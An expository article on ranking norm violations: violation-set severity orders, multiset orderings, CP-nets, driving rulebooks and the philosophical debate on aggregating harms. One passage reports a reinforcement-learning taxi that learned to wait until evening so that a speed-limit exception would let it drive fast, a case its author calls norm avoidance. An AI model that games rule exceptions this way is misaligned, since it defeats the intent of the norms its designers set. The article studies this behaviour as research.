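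The 2018 formula fixes this by letting different violations in B outrank different violations in A. Here k outranks p and m outranks q, so {p, q} is better than {k, m}. The algorithm in the 2015 paper already worked this way. It lists every preference that some norm supports, then deletes a preference if a norm counts against it and no graver norm counts in its favour. It never checks for a single norm that outranks all the others, so it doesn't compute the formula given earlier in the same paper.

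The harbour example could not have revealed the mistake because its norms fall into three ranked layers. If any violation in B outranks a violation in A, the gravest violation in B does too, so the two formulas agree. They can differ only when the severity order has separate branches, as in the hospital example.

### Repeated breaches and shunting yards

Computer scientists had been using the same order since the 1970s to prove that programs eventually stop. *Proving Termination with Multiset Orderings* (Dershowitz and Manna, 1978) defines it on multisets, which are collections that may contain the same item several times and can therefore represent an agent's repeated violations of a norm. Removing at least one item from a multiset and adding any finite number of smaller items, possibly none, makes the multiset smaller. For example, {3, 3, 4, 0} is greater than {3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2}, because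 replacing the 4 with two 3s and two 2s and removing the 0 turns the first into the second.

One of Dershowitz and Manna's examples is a program that empties a shunting yard. It repeatedly picks a train, removes it if it has only one car, and otherwise splits it into two shorter trains. Each step makes the multiset of train lengths smaller in their ordering, even though a split increases the number of trains. They prove that multisets can keep getting smaller forever only if their elements can. Train lengths can't, so the program eventually empties the yard.

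If we replace "smaller" with "less severe", this becomes the violation-set order, although neither paper by Gasparini and colleagues cites it. It extends the violation-set order to lists with repetitions. Exposing the drone 100 times is still better than letting one boat through. Exposing it 100 times and letting one boat through is better than letting two through, because one breach of O3 cancels from each side. The termination result also carries over, so an agent that keeps swapping a violation for any number of less severe ones will eventually run out of swaps.

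Dershowitz and Manna's ordering is simpler to apply when the severity order ranks every pair of norms. One sorts each list of violations from gravest to mildest and compares the lists like words in a dictionary. In their example, (4, 3, 3, 0) is greater than (4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0), even though the second list is longer, because the lists first differ in the third place, where 3 is greater than 2.

### Fifteen levels

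Some uses of the order need a number for each state. Gasparini and colleagues wanted to give the states of the harbour to PRISM, a program that checks whether a modelled system can reach certain situations. With numbered states, they could check whether the team can carry out its task without exceeding a given severity level. In the later article, they needed levels for planning.

They get the numbers by topological sorting, a standard way to put items in a sequence that respects a partial order:

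1. Find all the states to which no other state is preferred, and give them level 1.
2. Remove them.
3. Find all the states to which no remaining state is preferred, and give them level 2.
4. Continue until no states are left.

A state's severity level is therefore one more than the number of steps in the longest chain of improvements that starts from it.

When a boat is in the restricted area, the harbour has 18 possible violation sets. The drone may be watching, or only the helicopter, or neither. The team may intercept the boat, only report it, or do neither. The drone may or may not reveal its location. Sorting the sets by severity gives 15 levels.

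| Watching and hiding | Boat intercepted | Boat only reported (O3 broken) | Neither (O3 and O4 broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1, O2 and O5 all kept | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Only O1 or only O5 broken | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| O1 and O5 broken | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| O1 and O2 broken | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| O1, O2 and O5 broken | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Every state in which somebody intercepts the boat has a lower level than every state in which nobody does. The same pattern repeats within each column. The workshop paper places the states that break O4 at level 10 and above, but they must start at level 11 because there are 15 levels. This matters for anyone who uses the levels as thresholds, since level 10 contains a state in which the team did report the boat.

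The levels lose some of the information in the severity order. Exposing the drone and taking it off its post are incomparable in that order, but both are assigned level 2, as if they were equally severe. This may be harmless if the agent just needs to pick one.

The levels can also rank combinations of violations that the partial order doesn't compare. Suppose an agent can break any combination of three norms, a, b and c, and none is ranked as more severe than another. Full obedience gets level 1, each single breach gets level 2, and each pair gets level 3, so breaking a alone gets a better level than breaking b and c together. Now suppose a forbids injuring a patient, while b and c each forbid a late delivery. If the designer forgot to rank a above the others, the agent will prefer one injury to two late deliveries, because the lesser violations add up. This can't happen when the designer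 has ranked a above b and c, because the levels always respect the rankings in the partial order.

The harbour example in the workshop paper had a similar result before it included a severity order. Without that order, {O3} is on level 2 and {O1, O5} is on level 3, so reporting an intruder and leaving it alone ranks better than having the drone intercept it while the helicopter watches.

A state's level also depends on which other states are possible. If b and c can only be broken together, for instance because one switch controls both, then the only state better than {b, c} is full obedience. {b, c} therefore moves up to level 2 and ties with {a}, even though none of the three violations has become more or less serious.

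### Other ways to compare combinations

The violation-set order has several simpler alternatives, the simplest of which is counting. Arieli, van Berkel and colleagues, in *Deontic Reasoning Based On Inconsistency Measures*, use counts to measure how much conflict a set of norms contains. The measure they examine most closely is the smallest number of norms that must be set aside to remove the conflict. If two norms require p and one requires not-p, that number is one, because setting aside the norm that requires not-p is enough. Counting makes sense when the norms are about equally important, which they aren't in the harbour.

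Subset inclusion is the cautious rule from prohairetic deontic logic, under which one set of violations is better than another only if it leaves out some of the other's violations and adds none. Another rule is to compare only the worst violation in each set. A third is to sort the norms into layers and compare the number of violations in the top layer, moving down a layer whenever the numbers are equal.

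The table shows which set is better in each of three comparisons. In the last column, a, b and c are unranked, and the rules that need layers put all three in the same layer.

| Rule | {O1, O5} or {O3} | {O3} or {O3, O5} | {a} or {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | {O3} | {O3} | {a} |
| Subset inclusion | incomparable | {O3} | incomparable |
| Worst violation only | {O1, O5} | equal | equal |
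| Counts level by level | {O1, O5} | {O3} | {a} |
| Violation-set order | {O1, O5} | {O3} | incomparable |
| Violation-set order, flattened into levels | {O1, O5} | {O3} | {a} |

The drawback of looking only at the worst violation is that after a grave violation, further lesser ones make no difference. Once the team has let a boat through, it has no reason to keep the drone hidden. It also has no reason to send the report, because O3 and O4 are in the same layer and the team has already broken O3. Contrary-to-duty norms are supposed to help in exactly this situation.

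Counting violations level by level is a stronger alternative to the violation-set order. It gives the agent a reason to avoid every further breach, and it never lets lesser violations outweigh a graver one. If the severity order ranks every pair of norms, counting and the violation-set order agree completely. The workshop paper describes its own order as level-by-level counting at one point, although its algorithm does something different when norms are unranked. Counting can't leave {a} and {b, c} incomparable. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether the designer left the norms unranked on purpose.

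The rules also differ when violations are spread over time. Gasparini and colleagues compare a team that breaks two unranked, unrelated norms at the same time with a team that breaks them one after the other. Counting level by level ranks the two teams equally. With severity levels, the second team does better because it never goes beyond level 2, while the first passes through a level 3 state. They admit that this may be unexpected, but defend it because they want to limit the possible consequences of violations, not the total sanctions.

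Their reason for not switching to counts is that they don't see how counting would give proper weight to contrary-to-duty norms. Suppose one team lets two boats through and reports both, while another intercepts one boat and lets the other through without a report. The first team breaks O3 twice, and the second breaks O3 once and O4 once. Each has two violations in the top layer, so they tie on counts. With severity levels, the unreported boat puts the second team on level 11, while the first team never goes beyond level 6.

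### Norms for limiting the damage

Contrary-to-duty norms need no special treatment in the violation-set order. The owner of an inland cottage can't break the rule that a fence must be white without also breaking the rule against fences. The white fence's violation set is therefore a subset of the black fence's, so the white fence is better under any severity order. O3 and O4 work the same way, so the designer doesn't have to rank one against the other.

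Severity matters when an agent can limit the damage from one violation only by committing another. Suppose a sixth harbour norm, O6, forbids radio transmissions, and the team has failed to intercept a boat and can only report it by radio. If it doesn't report the boat, it violates {O3, O4}, and if it does, it violates {O3, O6}. Both options violate O3, so the choice depends on whether O4 is more severe than O6. If the designer hasn't ranked O4 and O6, the two options are incomparable.

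van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, in *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, also derive an order over states from a ranking of rules, but they start from the contrary-to-duty norms themselves. They write a list of increasingly tolerant standards. For the rules "do not murder" and "if you murder, murder gently", the strict standard is that there is no murder, and the tolerant one is that there is either no murder or a gentle one. Each state's position depends on how many standards it meets, which gives three groups: no murder, gentle murder and violent murder. To find out what to do after a violation, one restricts every standard to the states that are still possible and takes the strictest one that somebody can still meet. After a murder has become unavoidable, that is the standard of killing gently.

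A severity order produces a ranking of states, so the designer doesn't have to know the complete ranking in advance. Gasparini and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could reproduce all their levels without a severity order, by writing a first norm that requires level 1, a second that requires level 2 if level 1 can't be reached, and so on down the list. But the designer would then need the complete ranking before writing the norms. In the harbour, a few statements about five norms are enough to rank 18 violation sets.

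### Why not use CP-nets?

Programmers who want an agent to follow preferences without numbers often use a CP-net, where CP stands for *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". The designer lists variables and specifies which value of each is better, possibly depending on the values of others. A program can then directly compare two states that differ in a single variable, and it compares other states by chaining these comparisons.

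Gasparini and colleagues argue that CP-nets can't express contrary-to-duty norms. Their example is a version of the harbour in which exactly one aircraft should be watching:

- N1: The drone should watch.
- N2: If the drone is watching, the helicopter should not.
- N3: If the drone is not watching, the helicopter should.

Having only the drone watch is best because it breaks no rules. Having both watch breaks N2, and having only the helicopter watch breaks N1. These two states are incomparable without a severity order. Having neither watch breaks N1 and N3, which is worse than having only the helicopter watch.

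Translating the three norms into a CP-net produces a complete ranking, from best to worst: drone alone, both, helicopter alone, neither. None of the norms determines whether "both" should rank above "helicopter alone". The CP-net places it higher because, when the helicopter does the same thing in two states, the state with a watching drone ranks higher. In effect, a CP-net treats an unconditional preference as more important than any preference that depends on it.

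If the designer tried to remove the unwanted ranking by applying the preference for a watching drone only when the helicopter isn't watching, the network would no longer rank full obedience above a breach of N1. "Drone alone" and "helicopter alone" differ in both variables, so the program can compare them only through another state, and the change breaks the only chain connecting them. (Gasparini and colleagues name the preference based on N3 as the one to remove, apparently by mistake, since it doesn't rank these two states.) A later extension of CP-nets lets the designer rank the variables by importance, but only when the preferences over them don't depend on each other, and here what the helicopter should do depends on what the drone is doing.

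"Other things being equal" is also a weak condition in a place like the harbour. A preference for the drone to intercept can't be applied by changing only whether it intercepts, because the drone can't intercept and stay hidden.

Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor (2020), in *A Ceteris Paribus Deontic Logic*, nevertheless represent obligations with CP-nets. They define an obligation as a strict preference, other things being equal, and a permission as a weak preference. They argue that if each norm concerns a single fact, a CP-net that allows indifference reproduces the preferences that follow from the norms. In their example, the mayor of a seaside town requires fences where there are dogs, forbids fences where there are no dogs, and allows cats everywhere.

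The CP-net for this town also ranks having no dog above having one, so the order to fence in a dog works like a contrary-to-duty norm. From best to worst, the outcomes are no dog and no fence, a fence without a dog, a dog with a fence, and a dog without a fence. So the claim that CP-nets can't express contrary-to-duty norms is too strong. But the network also ranks a fence without a dog above a dog with a fence, and the mayor never decided that.

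## Priorities among rules that can be broken by degrees

An inland cottage either has a fence or it doesn't, but a driver can exceed a speed limit by 2 km/h or by 60. Under the violation-set order, both speeds count as the same violation. A designer could write a separate norm for each band of speeds, as Tummala and Inclezan do, but that still ignores differences within a band. Researchers working on self-driving cars use a method between penalties and severity orders. They measure how badly a car breaks each rule, but never let improvements on less important rules make up for a worse breach of a more important one.

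### Rules as measurements

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the version they used at nuTonomy, a company that was developing self-driving cars. Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x). An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road, not just the car. The number is zero if the car complies fully, and it increases with the severity of the violation.

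The crudest measure of violating a 45 km/h limit is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Under this measure, a car that has to speed for a moment has no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues recommend measuring how long the car stays above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will still brake without a separate contrary-to-duty obligation to do so.

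How a violation is measured can change which outcome is best. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules for testing self-driving software. The area of the car outside the road is a natural measure of leaving it, but this stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so they add the squared distance from the road. For keeping clear of other vehicles, they consider both the largest shortfall in distance during a drive and the sum of all shortfalls. Using the largest shortfall favours a drive with no very close pass, while using the sum counts heavily against a drive with constant small infringements. So the question of whether small violations add up can arise within a single rule.

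### Passing a parked car

A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with a preorder of priority, which works like a partial order but also lets two rules share a rank. Censi and colleagues derive an order over outcomes from it. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r on which x scores worse (r(x) > r(y)), there is a higher-priority rule r′ on which x scores better (r′(x) < r′(y)). Two outcomes tie only if they have the same score on every rule.

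Suppose a car has to pass a parked vehicle on an empty road, and can either squeeze past within its lane or cross the lane line. This simplifies an example from Censi and colleagues, and the distances are invented.

| Rule | Squeeze past | Swing out |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance (shortfall below 1 m) | 0.3 m | 0 m |
| Lane keeping (distance over the line) | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| Path length | 60 m | 61 m |

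Path length has the lowest priority. If the designer leaves clearance and lane keeping unranked, the two trajectories are incomparable, because squeezing past is worse on clearance, swinging out is worse on lane keeping, and no higher-ranked rule offsets either disadvantage. If clearance outranks lane keeping, swinging out is better, because it is worse only on lane keeping and path length, which both rank below clearance. If lane keeping outranks clearance, squeezing past is better. Censi and colleagues ran their planner with each ranking. The path crossed the lane boundary when clearance came first and stayed in the lane when lane keeping came first.

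The violation-set order follows the same pattern, except that it applies to the violations found only in A, whereas a rulebook's order applies to the rules on which A is worse. If every measure can only be 0 or 1, the two orders are identical. Censi and colleagues don't cite Gasparini and colleagues, but their proof that the order has no cycles resembles the earlier one. When the designer ranks every pair of rules, the result is lexicographic comparison.

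### Changing a rulebook without overturning it

Censi and colleagues want national regulation to settle the most important priorities and leave the rest to local authorities and manufacturers. This works only if local authorities and manufacturers don't reverse the priorities already set. Censi and colleagues describe three changes that meet this condition.

- **Adding a priority.** The designer ranks two rules that were unranked. Every existing judgement depends on some rule outranking another, and all those rankings remain.
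- **Merging two rules of equal rank.** The designer replaces them with one measure, such as a weighted sum with positive weights. An outcome that was at least as good on both rules, and better on one, is also better on the sum. Any rule that outranked one of the pair also outranked the other, so those judgements survive too.
- **Adding a rule below all the others.** The new rule can only decide between outcomes that previously tied.

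All three changes preserve every judgement that one outcome is strictly better than another. The first two also preserve ties, but adding a rule at the bottom can break them.

The guarantee doesn't cover adding a rule above an existing one. One of the rare rules that Censi and colleagues mention is "do not scare farm animals". Suppose two routes are equally good except that one is ten metres shorter and runs close to a herd. The old rulebook prefers the shorter route. A new rule about animals reverses this preference if it outranks path length. Otherwise, the car will take the shorter route and scare the animals. A local authority can therefore rely on the guarantee only for rules that matter less than everything already in the rulebook.

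Merging rules also introduces weights. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues combined a penalty for changing lanes too close to a junction with a penalty for turning sharply, and the weight on turning changed the path. Two papers that extend rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), describe weighted sums as the case in which all rules have equal rank. This description is slightly loose, because under the definition they share with Censi and colleagues, equal rank alone makes one outcome better than another only if it is at least as good on every rule. To get a weighted sum, the designer must also choose the weights.

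### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

Steering a car takes more than a ranking of finished trajectories. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour et al., 2021) presents a controller based on a stricter kind of rulebook, in which any two rules either belong to the same class or have a definite order. In its small example, avoiding collisions is in the top class, lane keeping and the speed limit are in the middle class, and comfort is in the bottom class.

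The controller works as follows:

1. It translates each rule into a limit on steering and acceleration that keeps the car within the rule.
2. It looks for the cheapest way to drive within all these limits.
3. If there is none, it relaxes rules of low priority and adds the size of their violations to the cost, so that it breaks them as little as possible.
4. If that isn't enough, it relaxes more important rules.

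If a pedestrian walks into the lane, the car may be unable to avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed all at once. A controller that relaxes the less important rules first will drop below the minimum speed or leave the lane. It never relaxes the car's physical limits, such as maximum braking.

Xiao and colleagues also use the controller to test other planners, failing a trajectory if the controller can find one that violates the rules less. They compare two trajectories by the most important class of rules that each violates, and prefer the trajectory whose class is less important. If the classes are the same, they prefer the trajectory with the lower maximum violation score in that class, and if those scores are also equal, they treat the trajectories as equivalent. This makes any two trajectories comparable, but it has the usual drawback of considering only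 the worst violation. If two trajectories involve the same unavoidable collision and one also breaks the speed limit, the order that Censi and colleagues define ranks the speeding trajectory as worse, while this method treats the two as equivalent.

### Which drive looks more reasonable?

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested whether a rulebook agrees with human judgement. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic situations, then showed people pairs of videos of the same situation and asked which drive was more reasonable. The 65 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test on easy pairs. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. More than 90% of the judgements favoured the same drive on 763 pairs, and the majority was 60% or less on 180 pairs.

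Experts had written the rulebook without seeing these judgements. It had 14 rules, with collisions at the top and lane maintenance near the bottom. It didn't rank the drives in 118 of the pairs, mostly because the most serious violations were of left and right clearance, which the experts had not ranked against each other. On the remaining pairs, its ranking matched people's overall preference 78.9% of the time. Guessing would have matched that preference about half the time, and the median participant agreed with it 84.1% of the time.

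The gap between the rulebook and the median participant is small, especially since the participants' own votes helped determine the overall preference. But the experiment tested only one ordering. A different order of the same 14 rules might do better or worse, so the result is weak evidence about whether strict priority is the right method. The simulations were also simple, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other vehicles didn't react to the car. Helou and colleagues admit that the videos didn't always make clear whether a collision had occurred, which weakens the evidence about the most serious violations in particular.

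In 2026, Chang and colleagues compared their 19 rules with the same judgements, and report that the rules and their priorities align well with those judgements. They organise the rules into a hierarchy that users can adapt to different driving situations. In *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021) had instead argued for a single rulebook for every situation, so that a car would act consistently in situations that nobody had tested.

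Chang and colleagues mention a Waymo car that swerved to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Almost any rulebook would support the Waymo's choice. The Tesla's choice is harder to defend if comfort always ranks below keeping to the correct side of the road, but a designer who adapts priorities to the situation could allow it on an empty road. But a designer with that freedom can also justify almost any behaviour after the fact.

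Exceptions are another way to handle such cases. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke in which a car must not cross a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. A car that uses this exception breaks no rule. Under a rulebook, a car that crosses the line to avoid a collision makes the right choice but still violates lane keeping. The seaside fence is likewise a permitted exception, whereas the white inland fence is still a violation.

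Published rulebooks are still fairly small. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in use in 2019, and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules for evaluating a car's behaviour. At least two of these, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that never register a violation, and two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded human drive. The paper puts yielding to cross traffic on the same priority level as limits on jerk and sideways acceleration.

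### Weights within a level

A designer with 200 rules in a dozen groups also needs a way to compare violations within a group. The weights and priorities in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* provide one. For each priority level z, the agent adds up the violations of the rules on that level:

W_z = the sum of wᵢnᵢ over all rules i with priority z

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ is the number of breaches. The agent then compares the totals lexicographically.

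The paper's example is a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. Its rule against leaving with unpaid goods has priority 1, and its rule to leave with everything has priority 0. Each item counts separately.

| Plan | Items stolen (priority 1) | Items left behind (priority 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one item | 0 | 1 |
| Buy one item and steal the other | 1 | 0 |
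| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot buys one item. The weights don't matter here because each level has only one rule. But suppose the designer adds a priority-0 rule against keeping the customer waiting, with a weight of 1 per minute, and gives each missing item a weight of 10. The robot will then spend up to ten extra minutes to get an item, but it won't steal one however long the shopping list is.

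Grouping rules into priority levels, and allowing trades only within a level, is useful when the designer knows how to weigh some violations against each other but wants to protect other rules from any trade. It also keeps explanations short. If someone asks the robot why it didn't leave with everything, it can answer that this would have broken a more important rule. But the designer has to decide where each level ends, and moving a rule up one level changes its penalty from finite to infinite.

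### The taxi that waits for evening

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis from March 2026, uses just two priority levels. The agent first minimises violations, then maximises reward, as in Neufeld's design. Alcaraz adds a way to decide when a norm applies, based on arguments from the people and organisations it affects.

For a self-driving taxi, the pipeline works like this:

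1. A program called the judge turns the current situation into facts, such as "the taxi has stopped on the road" and "there is free parking nearby".
2. Models of the taxi company and the police supply arguments about each norm. The company's model argues that taxis may stop on the road, and the police model replies that this exception doesn't hold when there is parking nearby.
3. The judge works out whether the norm survives these arguments. If it does and the taxi has broken it, the judge records a violation.
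4. The taxi updates its estimates of future violations and future reward.
5. When choosing its next action, the taxi keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

In one example, the taxi has to pick up a customer in a 50 km/h zone. Stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 but breaks the parking norm. Driving to the parking place at 70 km/h has an expected reward of 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving there at 50 km/h or 30 km/h breaks neither norm, and the taxi chooses 50 km/h, which has an expected reward of 60 rather than 40.

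Alcaraz argues against simply subtracting a penalty from the reward, because if rewards have no upper limit, one may be large enough to make a violation worthwhile. He also points out that a designer could record the violations of each norm separately and rank the norms.

The taxi agent learned to follow the norms in a small simulated town. After two million training steps, it earned 77 points out of a theoretical maximum of 79, without any violations. In another version of the town, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi picked up its passenger, and the speed limit had an exception for evening trips with a passenger. The taxi learned to wait until evening before collecting its passenger so it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Strict priority can't prevent it, because the taxi breaks no norm that is in force.

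### One centimetre of clearance

Strict priority is awkward for rules that can be broken by degrees, because even a tiny improvement on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. Suppose a car must keep one metre from parked vehicles, and this clearance rule outranks lane keeping. The car can pass a parked vehicle at 70 cm while staying in its lane, or at 71 cm with most of the car on the wrong side of the road. Both options break the clearance rule, but the rulebook ranks the second higher because it gives one more centimetre of clearance.

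When violations are measured continuously, even a tiny improvement on the top rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. This problem doesn't arise in the violation-set order, where the smallest possible gain on an important norm is avoiding a whole violation. With continuous measures, two trajectories that both break the top rule will hardly ever break it to exactly the same degree, so the less important rules matter mainly when both trajectories satisfy it. Thresholds help with this. If the car can pass at 1.2 m or 1.3 m, both options score zero on clearance, and lane keeping decides. But if the options are 99 cm and 100 cm, the extra centimeter still outweighs any difference in lane keeping.

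Strict priority is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. Many people would accept any amount of discomfort for a slightly lower risk of killing a pedestrian. The case for strict priority is weaker for rules in the middle of a rulebook, and Censi and colleagues say that all priorities except human safety at the top are open for discussion.

In their own collision experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to brake in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way. This impact is faster, and the car would make the same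 choice however much faster it was.

When an agent learns, the small gain may only reflect error in its estimates. Alcaraz gives an example in which one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, while another has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. Strict priority selects the first. But the agent has learned these figures by trial and error, and Alcaraz warns that estimates as close as 0.999 and 0.998 can make it discard an action that is practically as good.

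A designer can avoid such choices by merging the two rules into a weighted sum, but then a large enough improvement on the less important rule can again justify breaking the more important one. The designer can instead keep the priority but allow some slack, so that the car may give up a centimetre of clearance to stay on its own side of the road.

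## Whether many small violations can outweigh a grave one

Slack deals with a small loss on an important rule. It is harder to weigh one grave violation against a very large number of minor ones. With finite penalties, enough minor violations can outweigh the grave one, whereas under a severity order no number of them can. Moral philosophers debate the same choice under the name "aggregation", usually about harms to people rather than broken rules.

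### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example against adding up small harms to outweigh a grave one in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment at a television station has fallen on a man, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait an hour for the match to end, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

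In Scanlon's theory, each person can object to a principle only on their own behalf. A viewer can complain about missing fifteen minutes of football, and Jones can complain about an hour of electric shocks. Nobody experiences the combined annoyance of all the viewers, so no viewer's complaint is as strong as Jones's.

Taken strictly, this reasoning also rules out adding up smaller harms that are close in severity to the larger one, so one death would outweigh any number of people losing the use of their legs. Few people accept that. According to Hart, the ideal view would imply that we should save the people facing paraplegia rather than the one facing death, and that we should still rescue Jones during the match. Survey evidence is limited, but a substantial majority in one survey shared intuitions of this kind.

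*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) proposes adding up people's claims to help, but counting only those that are relevant, meaning strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Many lesser claims can therefore outweigh a graver one, but only if each is relevant. Being permanently bedridden is close enough to death to count against it, but a very minor harm isn't, however many people suffer it. Voorhoeve's test of relevance is whether we could sympathise with someone who put their own weaker claim ahead of a stranger's stronger one. Most of us could sympathise with a man who saved his own legs rather than a stranger's life, but not with one who let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

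A norm designer could borrow this idea and let a violation count against a graver one only if the two are close in severity. But Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) argues that views of this kind break plausible consistency requirements. Suppose one option leaves 1,000 people with sprained ankles and the other leaves 1,100. The first is better. Now add one death to each option. On a simple version of the view, sprains are too minor to count against a death, so they are ignored and the options tie, even though the deaths are equal and the second option still has 100 more sprains. The violation-set order avoids this problem because it removes whatever two sets share before comparing the rest. Mann defends the view against Tomlin in *The relevance view* and continues the defence in a doctoral thesis (2026).

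### A ladder of offences

The best argument for adding up harms doesn't require putting a number on any single harm. Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) starts from the modest judgement that a mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but not worse than billions of them. Enough headaches therefore outweigh a sprain, enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle, and so on up to some terrible mutilation, enough cases of which would outweigh one death. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death.

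The same argument applies to a series of offences ordered by severity. Suppose that 20 instances of each offence are worse than one instance of the next more serious offence.

| Offence | Number that outweighs one murder |
|---|---|
| Maiming | 20 |
| Robbery | 400 |
| Burglary | 8,000 |
| Shoplifting | 160,000 |
| Littering | 3,200,000 |

The figure of 20 is arbitrary. Replacing it with 1,000 raises the number of pieces of litter from 3.2 million to a million billion, which is still finite.

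The table also depends on comparisons still holding when both numbers are multiplied by the same factor, so that if 20 robberies are worse than one maiming, 400 are worse than 20 maimings. Norcross needs only an assumption weaker than a fixed ratio, namely that for any number of offences at one level of severity, some larger number at the next level down is worse.

The weak point is that each step in the argument needs separate support. That headaches can outweigh a sprain is no evidence that mutilations can outweigh a death. In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) argues that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption, and doubts the analogy Norcross uses to make the conclusion easier to accept.

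Norcross draws an analogy with speed limits. A national limit of 50 mph in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and the main benefit of not having one is convenience, but most people don't think the country is obliged to impose it. Norcross concludes that most of us already accept some deaths for the sake of many small benefits. One reply is that nobody can identify the people who die because of the higher limit. Norcross answers with the example of a governor who learns that a handful of people have survived a disaster in New York. Killing them with a bomb, without learning who they were, would be just as wrong as rounding them up, recording their names and killing them. A better reply may be that a speed limit exposes each driver to a small risk, whereas the original example involves killing someone for certain.

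### Two years of torture

In *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996), Larry Temkin used a similar chain to argue against transitivity, adapting an example by Stuart Rachels. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture. Life B is otherwise similar but contains four years of slightly less intense torture, life C contains eight years of something slightly milder, and so on. By life Y, the pain is only a mildly annoying hangnail. Each life seems worse than the one before it, because the pain lasts twice as long and is barely less intense. Yet Temkin thinks a lifelong hangnail, however long the life, is better than two years of torture.

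Norcross replies that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about life Y. After 24 doublings, the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years, which nobody can imagine. Two years of torture in a life that long is proportionally equivalent to about 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. Temkin suggests that a dozen steps might be enough, since about a dozen noticeable steps lead from red to violet. The hangnail would then last 8,192 years. But red is neither better nor worse than orange, so we can't use the color comparison to work out how much extra duration makes up for a milder pain.

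Norcross also describes a life with no torture but with tasteless food, a tedious job, a drafty room, a lumpy bed and a permanent hangnail. If the list of small miseries is long enough, the life isn't worth living, which makes it worse than a long life that is worth living despite two years of torture. Norcross admits this doesn't prove that a hangnail alone could be as bad as torture, but the example undermines the idea that only more torture could outweigh torture.

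Temkin explains the priority of torture with a badness score. Two years of torture might score 7, while a hangnail could never score more than 1, however long it lasted. Norcross points out that this conflicts with the rest of the example, in which a series of lives leads from torture to a hangnail and each life is worse than the one before. The scores would have to rise from 7 at every step, so they couldn't end at 1 or below. If a hangnail can never reach the score for torture, at least one step must make things better. Likewise, a designer can't assign severity levels to a chain of offences so that the level rises at every step but ends lower than it started.

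### Getting off the ladder

Someone who doesn't accept that littering can outweigh murder could claim that the severity ordering has a sharp break, where a single offence is worse than any number of the next less serious offence. Dorsey (2009) defends this kind of priority for harms, arguing from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. The difficulty is that the break has to fall between adjacent harms. If it falls just below death, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds hard to believe. A lower break seems even less plausible to him.

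The break may be less abrupt than this. Perhaps its location is vague, like the number of grains of sand needed to make a heap. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that in some arguments of this form, a few of the steps are only "almost better". This relation isn't transitive, so a chain that includes such steps doesn't establish how its two ends compare. They developed the idea for comparisons between populations, but say it applies to other spectrum arguments too. On the ladder, a large number of robberies might be only almost worse than one maiming.

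Another option is to treat murder and littering as incomparable, but this gives less protection against murder than it seems to. Norcross considers a choice between killing an innocent person and allowing a vast number of headaches, on the assumption that the two are incomparable. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, both options are wrong. Both are permissible if the rule requires only that no alternative be better, so an agent following that rule would be free to kill.

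The most radical response is to give up transitivity. Norcross illustrates the cost with a runaway trolley whose driver has three buttons. The first kills one person, the second breaks a million people's legs, and the third gives ten billion people mild headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whichever button the driver chooses, another would have been better. (Doing nothing sends one car down each track and is worst of all.)

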